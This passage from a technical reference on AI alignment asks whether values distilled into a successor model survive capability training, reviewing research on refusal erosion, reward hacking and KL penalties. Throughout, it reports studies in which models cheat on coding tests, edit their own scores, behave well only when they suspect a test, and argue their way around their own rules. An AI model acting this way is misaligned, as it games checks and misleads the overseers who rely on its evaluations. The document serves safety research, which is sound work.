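| HealthBench | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| HealthBench Professional | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| General misalignment | 0.36 | 0.08 |
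| Alignment questions | 0.46 | 0.07 |
| Compliance with OpenAI's behaviour rules | 0.27 | 0.16 |

Both models learned to give worse health advice, but the damage spread much less beyond health advice in the model rewarded for beneficial traits. Its score on questions about its goals and preferences fell by 0.07, while the comparison model's fell by 0.46.

The comparison model had gone through no reinforcement learning at all, so the result does not show whether the beneficial-trait rewards helped or whether other effects of reinforcement learning did. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that large amounts of reinforcement learning might entrench a model's behaviour whatever the rewards are. Fine-tuning the control from their main experiment on the same bad advice would distinguish between the two explanations.

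They did use that control when they attacked the models with prompts. An instruction to act as a bad medical adviser lowered the control's average score on health and mental health tests from 0.395 to 0.144, and lowered the score of the model rewarded for beneficial traits from 0.455 to about 0.336. Rewarding beneficial traits therefore seems to add some protection of its own against hostile prompts. But a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so this is weak evidence about resistance to further training.

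### Rewards that ignore the value

The covariance result predicts that a disposition unrelated to reward will not change on average. Outside the study of refusals, the most encouraging evidence for this comes from Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), who trained models not to scheme, which includes secretly breaking rules and underperforming on purpose. According to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026), later reinforcement learning for capability weakened the effect of this training only slightly. These models were trained in the same order as the coding student, but with deliberate anti-scheming training in place of distillation. The type of value may also matter, since *Helpfulness Hurts* reports that a model's compassion for animals survived training on code but not training for helpfulness.

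It can be hard to tell whether a reward is neutral toward a value. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading voyages. In the documents about this world, dispatchers follow a charter that gives each voyage to the qualified crew with the fewest voyages that year, with further rules for ties. The obvious alternative is to pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained a 26-billion-parameter Gemma model on 190 million tokens about the charter, then on assignments where the crew required by the charter was also the cheapest. They then tested it on assignments where the two crews were different.

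How much more often the model followed the charter than a control that had never seen the charter documents depended heavily on the type of later training. After SFT, the gap was 34 percentage points. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, it was only 8 points, and both models usually chose the cheapest crew. When the model could reason in writing, it had a moderate lead over the control before reinforcement learning, and the lead shrank slightly during 256 steps of training. The model sometimes quoted the charter word for word in its reasoning and then chose the cheapest crew anyway.

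Either motive could earn the reward, and the price motive probably prevailed because the charter is harder to apply. Finding the lowest price takes one comparison, while the charter requires the model to check qualifications and then work through an ordered list of criteria. Without written reasoning, attempts based on price probably gave the right answer more often, and reinforcement learning would then have strengthened them. Baines and colleagues did not test this explanation, and they leave open whether the model ignored the rules or failed to remember some of them. If this explanation is correct, a value can reduce a model's reward simply by being difficult to act on.

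The coding student could face the same problem. Checking whether a fix worked and describing what failed take effort that could have gone into another attempt. If the developer limits answer length, being candid about failures may lower the pass rate even though the checker never penalises it.

### Rewards that oppose the value

Khursheed and colleagues tested the hardest case by first giving a model good values and then rewarding it for violating them. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, and wrote a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favour America, and prefer six particular cheeses. The last two rules are useful because the original model had neither preference, so any trace of them must come from the new training.

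The researchers taught the model the constitution through documents, then example answers, and then 60 steps of reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether the answers followed the rules. They call this character training. It worked well for the preferences, and it made the model less likely to answer harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. The control throughout was the original gpt-oss-20b, given the same later training.

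In one experiment, reinforcement learning rewarded the model for answering disguised harmful requests. On new requests of the same kind, the original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then, and after 120 steps they answered about as often as the original. When the researchers also rewarded the model for following its constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate still reached 65%. A model whose constitution lacked the rule against harm learned about as slowly as the other character-trained models, so that rule did not cause the initial delay.

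The character-trained models seem to have kept their knowledge of the rules while learning to find reasons not to apply them. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, in one case because a home-made knife was "just a small weapon". The figure for the original model was 34%. Putting the constitution back into the instructions did not bring the harmful-answer rate close to its starting level, as it might have if the disposition had only been masked.

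The other experiment is closer to the opening case of this reference. Khursheed and colleagues trained the models on coding tasks from *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson, Ivanov and Greenblatt, 2026), in which a program can pass the tests by cheating. The original model's rate of cheating on a set of impossible coding problems rose from 3% to 38%. The character-trained models also learned to cheat. Using about a quarter of the training to reward good conversational answers to questions about the constitution did not reduce the cheating, although some of those questions were about gaming a metric.

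Some of the character training did survive:

- On short writing tasks with an exploitable grading rule, such as a thank-you note scored by how often it uses words like "grateful", the character-trained models cheated about half as often as the original, even after reinforcement learning had taught both to cheat at coding.
- After the training on disguised harmful requests, the original model lied more on a test of honesty, while the character-trained models lied hardly any more than before.
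- The preference for certain cheeses mostly lasted through both kinds of training.

The preference for America often weakened, even when the later training did not oppose it and even when the constitution still earned reward. The two preferences were equally irrelevant to coding, so their different outcomes show that a disposition can drift for reasons that have little to do with the reward.

Khursheed and colleagues made their training harsher than a real developer's would be. Every coding task allowed cheating, and half of the prompts in the other experiment included the disguise. They also ran character training only once for each version of the constitution, on a single 20-billion-parameter model. Still, the result is strong evidence against relying on good initial values to protect a model from a reward that consistently favours violating them.

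Models can also learn to cheat without being told to. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026), presented at the ICML machine learning conference, describes four training environments with hidden loopholes. Depending on the environment, a model could earn more reward by behaving safely only when a situation looked like a test, copying text to raise an automatic metric, editing its own score, or claiming that its answers were correct. Models often discovered these strategies on their own, and their ordinary performance sometimes stayed the same or improved. The exploits also spread from a capable teacher model to student models through SFT.

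Even a small share of opposing examples can matter. In another of Baines and colleagues' experiments, GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, learned about the charter from 190 million tokens of documents and then had SFT on 8,192 assignments. When the charter and the price agreed in all the assignments, the model later followed the charter in 90% of the cases where they conflicted. When 164 of the examples (2%) instead showed a cheaper crew being chosen over the one the charter required, the model followed the charter in 13% of those cases. Similarly, a model taught to seek profit chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time after training on examples where the charter and the price agreed, and 46% of the time when 2% of the examples favoured the charter.

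These runs used SFT, mostly with one random seed, so the exact figures may not carry over to reinforcement learning. The reversal still makes sense, because 98% of the examples gave the model no reason to prefer either motive, and only the other 2% were direct evidence of which one its trainers wanted. A long run of capability training could contain a similar proportion of tasks with faulty checkers, and those tasks may influence a student's honesty far out of proportion to their number.

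### How broadly the developers taught the value

Teaching a value through many kinds of material can make it apply more widely. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resists temptations much like those in their tests. Misbehaviour on the tests fell only from 22% to 15%. When the transcripts also showed the AI reasoning about its ethics, misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

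They then tried conversations less similar to the tests, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives careful advice. Three million tokens of these worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the temptation scenarios, and the resulting model also did better on a wider automated assessment. Apparently, a model that learns to explain why an action is wrong can apply what it learned in more situations.

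Breadth may also help a value last. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) compared two versions of Qwen3-32B that other researchers had trained to take a philosophical view of impermanence, partly to make the model less attached to its own survival. One version learned only from example answers, while the other first trained on documents about the philosophy. Both behaved much better than the original model in scenarios where a model might let someone die or copy itself to another computer.

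The researchers then fine-tuned both versions on ordinary, harmless questions, using the student's own answers. At the worst point, the version taught by examples alone had lost 88% of its improvement over the original model, while the version with documents had lost 39%. Each figure comes from a single run. Harmless examples added after the value training restored lost skill but eroded the value, while mixing them in from the start preserved both. de la Fuente and Conmy tested only supervised fine-tuning and name capability-focused reinforcement learning as an important next step.

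Documents are a poor substitute for examples, though. In one experiment by Baines and colleagues, the fine-tuning examples demonstrated only five of the seven clauses in their invented world's charter. Models learned those five with or without the documents. On the other two, GLM-4.5-Air followed the charter 53% of the time with the documents and 19% without them, while a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model did so 37% and 26% of the time. The gain was smaller when the documents described the two clauses without showing anyone applying them.

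Breadth also seems to offer little protection once the reward opposes a value. Khursheed and colleagues taught their constitution in three different ways, and their models still learned to break it. They also compared constitutions that gave different reasons for the same rules, or no reasons, and found little difference after the opposing training. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' finding that reasons help, because the two teams tested different things. Reasons can help a model decide what to do in an unfamiliar situation, but they may do much less against thousands of rewards for doing something else.

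A developer who distils a predecessor's values can choose prompts to control how wide a range of the predecessor's behaviour the successor learns. If the prompts include only harmful requests, the successor may learn to refuse without learning the predecessor's wider caution. Prompts involving coding failures, business decisions and requests for ethical advice would give it more of the predecessor's behaviour to imitate, and the predecessor's explanations could teach it the reasons for that behaviour.

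### How far the test lies from the training

Value training tends to help less as tests become less similar to it. In OpenAI's midtraining experiment, it clearly helped on questions resembling the training documents but had no benefit on average when the model worked as an agent. Later training also tends to do less damage on tasks that differ more from it. Khursheed and colleagues' models readily cheated on coding problems like those in the later training but kept some of their restraint on writing tasks.

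A value is therefore most at risk on tasks that resemble the later training and differ from the training that taught the value. If the developer distilled the coding student's candour about failed tests mainly through conversation, then trained the student for months on code, that candour is more at risk than the student's refusals of harmful requests.

Conversation can be a particularly misleading test of whether a model has kept its values. After training that included the 2% of conflicting examples, GLM-4.5-Air made very different choices as a dispatcher, but its answers about the charter were still correct and still favored following rules over making a profit.

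### Does capability training fix a model's values?

The AI researcher Thomas Larsen has proposed a more general explanation. He hypothesizes that the parts of training most responsible for a model's capabilities also mostly determine its alignment. He compares shallow alignment training to making a student write "I won't do X" a hundred times, and deep training to raising a child within a moral tradition. He thinks current methods are closest to a high school ethics class, because most of a model's training has nothing to do with ethics.

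Larsen says an upbringing differs from a class in how much of the training is devoted to a value and in whether the model gained its abilities by acting on that value. He thinks the second matters more, because a model carrying out a long task relies on the habits it formed while learning to complete long tasks. If it formed those habits while being rewarded for passing tests, he argues, they will guide it more than a separate lesson in honesty.

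The hypothesis implies that a distilled student's values should be fairly secure at first, because the student learns them from the teacher together with its skills. The values should become less secure as later training supplies more of the student's ability. For example, a student that learned most of its programming after distillation would, when programming, behave largely as its later rewards had taught it to.

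OpenAI's midtraining experiment fits this well. On the chat and agent tests, further reasoning training changed the model's behaviour more than the documents had, and it improved behaviour on most of the chat tests. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* also offers some support. In several cases, the exploits it describes persisted more in models that had learned them through reinforcement learning than in models that had copied them through SFT. If the same is true of good dispositions, a value that a student copied from its teacher may be easier to remove than a habit it later learned through rewards.

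Other results suggest that the hypothesis is too strong. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026) tested versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash whose only post-training was SFT. On tests of harmful answers, ethical dilemmas and cheating at code optimisation, these models scored much like the finished ones, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning had set the models' values, the scores should have differed more. The researchers warn that the result may not apply to other models or to later versions of Gemini. A defender of the hypothesis could also reply that pre-training, which was the same for both sets of models, supplies most of a model's ability.

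Reinforcement learning builds on successes the model already sometimes achieves, so it is often unclear which stage of training produced an ability. Unless researchers decide in advance how to tell which stage did, they can make almost any result fit the hypothesis.

Khursheed and colleagues' experiments are harder to reconcile with it. Their brief opposing training overrode rules that the models had learned in three separate stages, even though it did not improve the models' scores on science questions or on following instructions. Jagadeesh and colleagues' results suggest something similar for good values. Conversations that made up 5% of the reinforcement learning improved behaviour on most tests, although the other 95% presumably supplied most of the new skill. In both cases, what the reward favoured seems to have mattered more than how much ability the training added.

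Similarity to the final task is another rival explanation. Long coding tasks give a model much of its skill at working as an agent, but they also resemble the work it will do for users. OpenAI's experiment cannot separate these explanations, because its documents differed from agent work in both respects. If similarity is the explanation, a developer could protect a student's honesty with a modest number of honest examples set in realistic coding work, even if the student learned its coding skill elsewhere.

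The values a model starts with may also influence what it learns from capability training. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* points out that a reward usually cannot distinguish a model that is being nice from one that is only pretending, so reinforcement learning may strengthen whichever motive is already there. *Toy Models of Initialisation Effects on RL Dynamics* (2026) makes a similar case with a simple mathematical model in which the strategies tried first affect the final strategy. If so, a predecessor's values could matter a great deal as a starting point, even if later training supplies most of the skill. Kutasov and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since their four versions remained different from one another under the same rewards. But Baines and colleagues' dispatchers started with different motives and behaved almost alike after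 training without written reasoning.

The evidence better fits a narrower version of Larsen's hypothesis, in which capability training most affects how a model behaves on the tasks it rewards, and can override earlier values there when they interfere with success. To test the original version, researchers could distil the same honest disposition into several students and train them on coding tasks where dishonesty never helps, because cheating always fails and admissions are not penalized. Some students would get easy tasks and learn little, while others would get hard tasks and improve a lot. If Larsen is right, the students that improved most should lose the most honesty.

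## Whether findings about refusals predict the fate of broader values

Researchers have tested the durability of refusals far more often than that of any other disposition. Their best-known finding, from 2023, is that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Inferring that a successor will lose its inherited values in the same way requires further assumptions, and the evidence for them is mixed.

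### The 2023 experiments

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, fine-tuned two safety-trained chat models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat, on ordinary datasets. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains conversations about images. Before and after one pass through the data, each model responded to 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 prohibited uses. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The share with the worst score was:

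| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo before | GPT-3.5 Turbo after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct | not tested | not tested | 0% | 18.8% |

Safety fell in every case, but only partly. Even after the Alpaca training, about two thirds of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers avoided the worst score. Training on ten openly harmful examples did much more damage, raising the share of its answers that got the worst score from 1.8% to 88.8%.

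Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage from Alpaca training worse. With 500 safety examples mixed in, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate after training was 19.7% instead of 31.8%, still well above its original rate. Using 1,000 examples did no better.

### Which data do the damage

Later researchers looked for the examples responsible. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) lists several ways of finding them, such as picking harmless examples that affect the weights much as harmful ones do. It also extends the 2023 finding to models trained on harmless audio.

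Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, suspected that refusals are weakest when the later training data resemble the original safety data. They trained their own safe versions of Llama 2 on 5,000 safety examples that were either similar or dissimilar to the Alpaca dataset, then fine-tuned them on Alpaca. The rate of harmful answers rose from about 7% to 44.7% with the similar examples and 39.7% with the dissimilar ones. The gap reached ten points only when they also mixed safety examples into the later training. With 1,000 original safety examples, a random selection did worse than either the similar or the dissimilar selection. The amount of safety data seems to have mattered more, since a model trained on the full set of about 7,700 examples ended at 32.3%.

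Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, showed that the damage doesn't depend on a few bad examples. Fine-tuning a Llama 3.1 model on 100 random Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate from 0% to 83.0%. Using the 100 examples whose effect on the weights least resembled that of harmful data reduced the damage, but the rate still rose to 54.2%. A second way of choosing low-risk examples helped less consistently.

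### Whether the refusals are really gone

Guo and colleagues think the fine-tuned model still represents harmful requests as harmful, but that this no longer leads it to refuse. In their measurements, the internal signal for refusing still grew through the later layers, but the signal for complying grew more. Training on 10 safety examples brought the attack success rate back to 0%. Just starting each answer with "I'm sorry" cut the rate from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in another.

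This looks more like masking than erosion, but the evidence isn't conclusive. An opening apology would make almost any model refuse more often. Guo and colleagues also copied the final layer's activations from the safe model into the damaged one, which restored 96.9% of the refusal signal. That is weak evidence about where the damage lies, because the final layer's activations almost completely determine the next word, whatever happened in earlier layers. A better test would be to give the same 10 safety examples to a model that never had safety training and see whether it learns to refuse as quickly.

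*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) surveys other explanations. Safety training may mainly affect the first few words of an answer, it may depend on a small set of weights, or the model may tend to revert towards its pre-trained behaviour. They can all be partly true, and they don't all apply equally to other dispositions.

### From refusals to inherited values

To predict from these findings that a successor will lose its predecessor's values, one has to assume that:

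- other dispositions wear away in much the same way as refusals;
- a distilled disposition is about as fragile as one from ordinary post-training;
- small fine-tuning runs affect a model in much the same way as a successor's capability training.

### Compassion for animals

*Helpfulness Hurts* tests the first assumption with a value far from refusal. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 3,000 synthetic texts expressing compassion for animals. They then measured its compassion with ANIMA, a test that includes questions such as how a farmer should deal with a herd of wild horses. The model scored 60.2% on the English questions. Further training in general helpfulness or coding had very different effects:

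| Further training | ANIMA score | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.2% | |
| SFT on helpfulness | 35.7% | −24.5 |
| SFT on coding | 65.2% | +5.0 |
| GRPO on helpfulness | 15.4% | −44.8 |
| GRPO on coding | 30.3% | −29.9 |

An earlier version of the paper gave the two GRPO scores as 18.7% and 32.0%, from slightly different sets of questions.

The SFT results support the comparison with refusals, since ordinary chat data weakened compassion even though it contained no arguments against compassion. Coding data did not measurably reduce compassion, and the small increase could be due to chance. *Helpfulness Hurts* also cites earlier experiments in which fine-tuning on code damaged safety less than fine-tuning on chat.

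The GRPO results are more surprising, because reinforcement learning preserved earlier behaviour better than SFT in most of the experiments on forgetting, but here reinforcement learning on code halved the score. One likely reason is that the reward came from a model trained on human preferences, not from running the code. Such a model may give higher scores to answers that leave out moral concerns the user didn't raise. The GRPO models may also have become worse at answering in general. On a separate test of moral reasoning in three languages, they scored 28.0% and 25.9%, while the SFT models scored 52.3% and 51.2%. The two GRPO runs also used different reward models, so the gap between them may not be due to the subject of the training.

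It is also unclear how compassionate the model was before the later training. In *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), plain Llama 3.1 8B scored 10.2% on ANIMA, but it had not learned to answer questions, which would lower its score whatever its values. Measured against that baseline, the synthetic texts added 50 points and SFT on helpfulness removed about half of them. A fairer baseline would be plain Llama given the same helpfulness or coding training, which the experiment did not include. Some of the loss also seems to have been general, because SFT on helpfulness cut the score on ANIMA's control questions from 56% to 22%.

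The main comparison uses 30 questions, one starting model and one automated judge. Still, the drop after SFT on helpfulness is large enough to show that harmless data can damage dispositions other than refusal.

### Political and religious opinions

*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies which side models take on survey questions that divide groups such as Democrats and Republicans. The researchers used SFT to give eleven copies of Llama 3.1 8B different political leanings, then trained them further on various mixtures of opinions from the two parties.

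A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced mixture removed the leaning from every copy, however strong. DPO on a balanced mixture left each copy close to where it started. Some training sequences that included GRPO couldn't return a strongly partisan model to neutral with any mixture. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO learns by comparing a model's own answers, so it learns little when the answers are nearly identical. This may protect a disposition that a model shows almost every time, as the covariance formula also predicts.

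SFT therefore seems able to overwrite opinions as easily as refusals, while the other methods often leave opinions in place. However, this training addressed the opinions directly. The coding student's training would include nothing about honesty, so its effect on honesty could be weaker or less predictable.

### Why refusals may be a special case

Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data consistently weakened refusals involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more than other refusals. A change in one kind of refusal is therefore an imperfect guide to changes in another, and probably a worse guide to changes in a model's honesty.

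Training on harmless chat data may also weaken refusals more than most other dispositions. Nearly every example shows a request followed by a cooperative answer, so the model is trained to comply thousands of times and rarely to refuse. The same could happen to any disposition that requires a model to say something the examples leave out, such as expressing concern for animals or admitting that a test failed. A disposition that the examples do show, such as giving clear explanations, should be more likely to survive.

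Refusals also differ in timing from the coding student's admission. A model's first few words often determine whether it refuses, so a small change there can reverse the whole answer. The admission comes at the end of a long piece of work and depends on the student having checked the result. It can therefore fail at more points, but a change in the student's opening words won't necessarily affect it.

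### Whether distillation makes a disposition more durable

Off-policy distillation is a form of SFT, so the simplest guess is that the dispositions it produces are about as fragile as those from any other SFT. Shang and colleagues' results complicate this guess, because their on-policy student's refusals lasted longer when the teacher had acquired its safety during pre-training.

Liu and colleagues also found that a teacher's training history affects how strongly it passes on its opinions. They chose teachers with opinions of similar strength but different training, and had them answer 5,000 questions from each of three datasets covering common sense, general knowledge and school mathematics. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the answers. Although the questions were not about opinions, the students' opinions diverged in every combination, each shifting toward its teacher's. The effect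 was largest for teachers trained with SFT followed by GRPO, and smallest for those trained with SFT followed by DPO. Liu and colleagues did not train the students any further, so their experiment does not show how long a transferred disposition lasts.

They did test durability in models that had not been distilled. Some of these had ended up favouring Democratic answers after three stages of training, but had leaned in different directions after the first stage. The researchers tried to reverse their answers, either with a prompt telling the model to ignore earlier instructions and choose the Republican answer, or by fine-tuning on Republican answers:

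| Leaning after the first stage | Answers reversed by the prompt | Answers reversed by fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Democratic | 11% | 28% |
| Neutral | 54% | 41% |
| Republican | 6% | 83% |

The models that had switched sides resisted the hostile prompt best and the fine-tuning worst. A developer who tested only with hostile prompts would have judged the models most easily changed by fine-tuning to be the most robust. After two stages of training instead of three, fine-tuning reversed 26%, 29% and 37% of answers, which is the same pattern but much weaker.

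A distilled student could resemble the models that switched opinions. If pre-training inclined it to cover up mistakes and distillation taught it to admit them, it might keep admitting them to an impatient user but stop doing so after later training. Starting from a student that already leans towards the teacher's values may therefore be safer. This extrapolates from multiple-choice opinions in one model, but testing it with distilled students would take few resources.

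### How a successor's training differs

Guo and colleagues' runs show why small fine-tunes are an awkward model of capability training. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones alone. For Llama 3.1 8B, the results on Alpaca were:

| Training | ASR | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 68.6% |
| Full fine-tuning, 100 examples | 75.4% | 55.0% |
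| Full fine-tuning, 5,000 examples | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| LoRA, 100 examples | 2.4% | 68.2% |
| LoRA, 5,000 examples | 44.8% | 65.3% |

Full fine-tuning on 5,000 examples left the model close to guessing on MMLU. A developer trying to build a better successor would discard that model, so the collapse of its refusals is poor evidence about training that makes a model more capable. The LoRA run on 5,000 examples is more worrying because the model kept most of its knowledge while its refusals weakened badly, and a developer who checked only its skills might not notice.

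**Data volume** is a reason to predict more erosion. A successor's capability training can involve far more than 5,000 examples, and the LoRA results show that damage can build up even when each update is gentle. But damage doesn't always rise steadily with more training. Full fine-tuning did most of its damage within the first 100 examples (about 25 updates), and Qi and colleagues found that more passes through Alpaca did not always make a model more harmful.

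If the successor learns mainly through RLVR, its refusals should erode less than they would under SFT, as Cho and colleagues' comparison of the two methods suggests. Candour could erode more or less under RLVR, depending on what the reward favours.

The effect of model size is unclear. Most of these experiments used models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Guo and colleagues leave open whether much larger ones are as fragile. Cho and colleagues' results with 32B models show that moderate size doesn't protect against SFT. A larger model might have more capacity to learn a skill without disturbing its values, but the refusal experiments don't test this.

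Continued safety training should reduce the erosion of refusals. Developers often include safety data in later training, but most of these experiments deliberately left it out. Guo and colleagues needed only 50 safety examples to restore refusals after training on 5,000 ordinary ones. Continued training would support candour in the same way only if someone wrote examples or rewards for it. In a real successor, refusals could therefore appear better preserved than values that nobody is maintaining, the reverse of what the fine-tuning experiments might suggest.

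### When the model recognises the test

Measuring the successor's values directly would avoid much of this guesswork, but a more capable model may realise it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models possible to oversee are weakening. The technical paper behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute expected. In 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026).

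Models sometimes seem to behave differently when they consider that they might be in a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a task that tempts models to cheat. When peralice added a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it tentative. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary-looking programming task with exploitable flaws, although it had cheated very little on most of peralice's purpose-built tests.

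An invented example shows how this could hide the loss of a disposition. Suppose a student cheats in only 5% of the tests it recognises, and that capability training makes it much better at recognising them:

| Student | Cheating when it suspects nothing | Tests it recognises | Measured cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newly distilled | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| After capability training, equally honest | 30% | 80% | 10% |
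| After capability training, less honest | 60% | 80% | 16% |

In the last row, the student's score has improved even though it has become twice as likely to cheat when it does not detect a test. A stable score would be just as misleading if more cheating and better test detection cancelled out. The problem is particularly serious for studies of whether values survive later training, because the training that might erode a value can also make the model better at detecting tests.

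Safety tests can also understate how well a model behaves in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in similar situations during real use. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test measured changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved them in opposite directions. A model's guess about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than whether it suspects it is being tested.

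A developer can't fix this by subtracting a standard amount from every score. Building tests from real tasks and recording what each version of the student appears to believe about them would help. *How we measure alignment* (OpenAI, 2026) describes combining fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, and deliberate attempts to expose misbehaviour. If the student reports a smaller share of its failed tests in ordinary use than the teacher did on comparable work, that should count for more than an unchanged score on an honesty benchmark.

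### What a developer can predict

The refusal findings give good reason to expect some of a successor's dispositions to change during later training, even if every training example is harmless. They also give good reason to be especially concerned about SFT on text from other sources, high learning rates, and data that repeatedly show the model acting against its values. There is some reason to expect that a small amount of safety training can restore refusals.

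Findings about refusals can't be used to estimate the coding student's honesty. It would be wrong to use the 75% attack success rate of Guo and colleagues' fine-tuned model as a forecast, because that model also became less capable and its training gave it no reason to hide mistakes. A developer also can't infer from intact refusals that the other values have survived, as Tang and Yen's student models showed.

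Refusals might still be useful as an early warning. To find out, researchers could measure refusals, candour and harm avoidance at regular intervals during the same capability training, across several runs. If refusals usually weakened first, a developer could use them to decide when to pause training and check the other dispositions. If candour fell while refusals held steady, as seems quite possible in coding, a developer who relied on refusal tests because they are the easiest to run would miss the decline.

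## Penalising distance from the teacher during capability training

A developer can try to protect inherited dispositions by making it costly for the student to move away from the teacher during capability training. Reinforcement learning then looks for the student that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(student || teacher)

This is the same penalised objective as before, with the teacher as the reference model. On-policy distillation becomes much the same when a developer adds a reward for correct results, as Xiaomi does when merging its specialists. With distillation alone, any departure from the teacher makes the loss worse, but with the added reward, a departure can earn more than it loses to the penalty.

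### How far the student can surpass the teacher

At the optimum, the student gives each answer the teacher's probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the total is 1. With a pass-or-fail reward, this multiplies the odds of passing by exp(1/β). If the teacher solves a problem with probability q, the student solves it with probability

q·exp(1/β) / ( q·exp(1/β) + 1 − q )

The student's success rate therefore depends heavily on how often the teacher succeeds:

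| β | Teacher solves it 20% of the time | 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 65% | 7% | 0.07% | 0.0007% |
| 0.2 | 97% | 60% | 1.5% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 99.6% | 69% | 2.2% |

The student can far surpass the teacher when the teacher sometimes finds a good answer, but if the teacher almost never finds one, the penalty keeps the student close to the teacher's level unless β is very small.

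Training can stall even sooner, because the student has to produce a correct answer before a reward can reinforce it. If it solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, it has a 0.6% chance of producing a correct answer in 64 attempts. Practice on easier problems may help the student solve harder ones, but the penalty still applies to its full distance from the teacher. A student that always solves a problem the teacher solves once in a million diverges from the teacher by at least 13.8 nats. The penalty for that divergence exceeds a reward of 1 unless β is below about 0.07.

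A small β gives little protection to a disposition that lowers reward. On the hard coding tasks from earlier, honest attempts pass 5% of the time and cheating always passes. Suppose the teacher is honest 99% of the time and the student's honest work doesn't improve. At the optimum, the student is honest 94% of the time with β = 0.5, 46% with β = 0.2 and under 1% with β = 0.1. But β = 0.5 would also limit the student to a 7% success rate on problems the teacher solves 1% of the time.

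### Choosing the reference model

The usual reference model here would be a copy of the newly distilled student. If distillation were perfect, using the teacher instead would make no difference. But suppose the teacher reports 95% of its failed tests and the newly distilled student reports 80%. A penalty on distance from the copy holds the student near 80%, while a penalty on distance from the teacher keeps pulling it towards 95%.

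Penalising distance from the teacher is undesirable on tasks where the student is already better. In Shang and colleagues' experiments, the teacher, SafeLM, is safe but weak, so penalising distance from it on every prompt would make its students lose skills they had before distillation. A developer could use the teacher as the reference on prompts that test values and a frozen copy of the student on all other prompts.

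The teacher may also have a different tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. The penalty compares the two models' probabilities for the next token, so both must split text in the same places. When they don't, as with SafeLM and the Llama students, the developer can match groups of tokens with the GOLD method. Alternatively, the developer can have each model score the finished answer and estimate the divergence from the average difference between their log probabilities. This gives only one noisy number per answer and doesn't show which words caused the difference. A copy of the student avoids the problem because it has the same tokenizer.

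### What a small divergence guarantees

Suppose that on some prompt the teacher shows a behaviour with probability t and the student shows it with probability s. Sorting all possible answers into those that show the behaviour and those that don't can only lower the divergence, so

KL(student || teacher) ≥ s ln(s/t) + (1 − s) ln( (1 − s)/(1 − t) )

The right-hand side is zero and flat at s = t. Its second derivative with respect to s is 1/(s(1 − s)), which is never below 4, so the right-hand side is at least 2(s − t)². Rearranging gives

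|s − t| ≤ √(KL/2)

This result is known as Pinsker's inequality. A divergence of 0.02 nats allows the behaviour's rate to move by at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points. The limit applies to every behaviour, including ones nobody measured. The longer formula gives a stricter limit for behaviours the teacher almost always shows. At 0.02 nats, a behaviour the teacher shows 99% of the time can fall only to about 96%.

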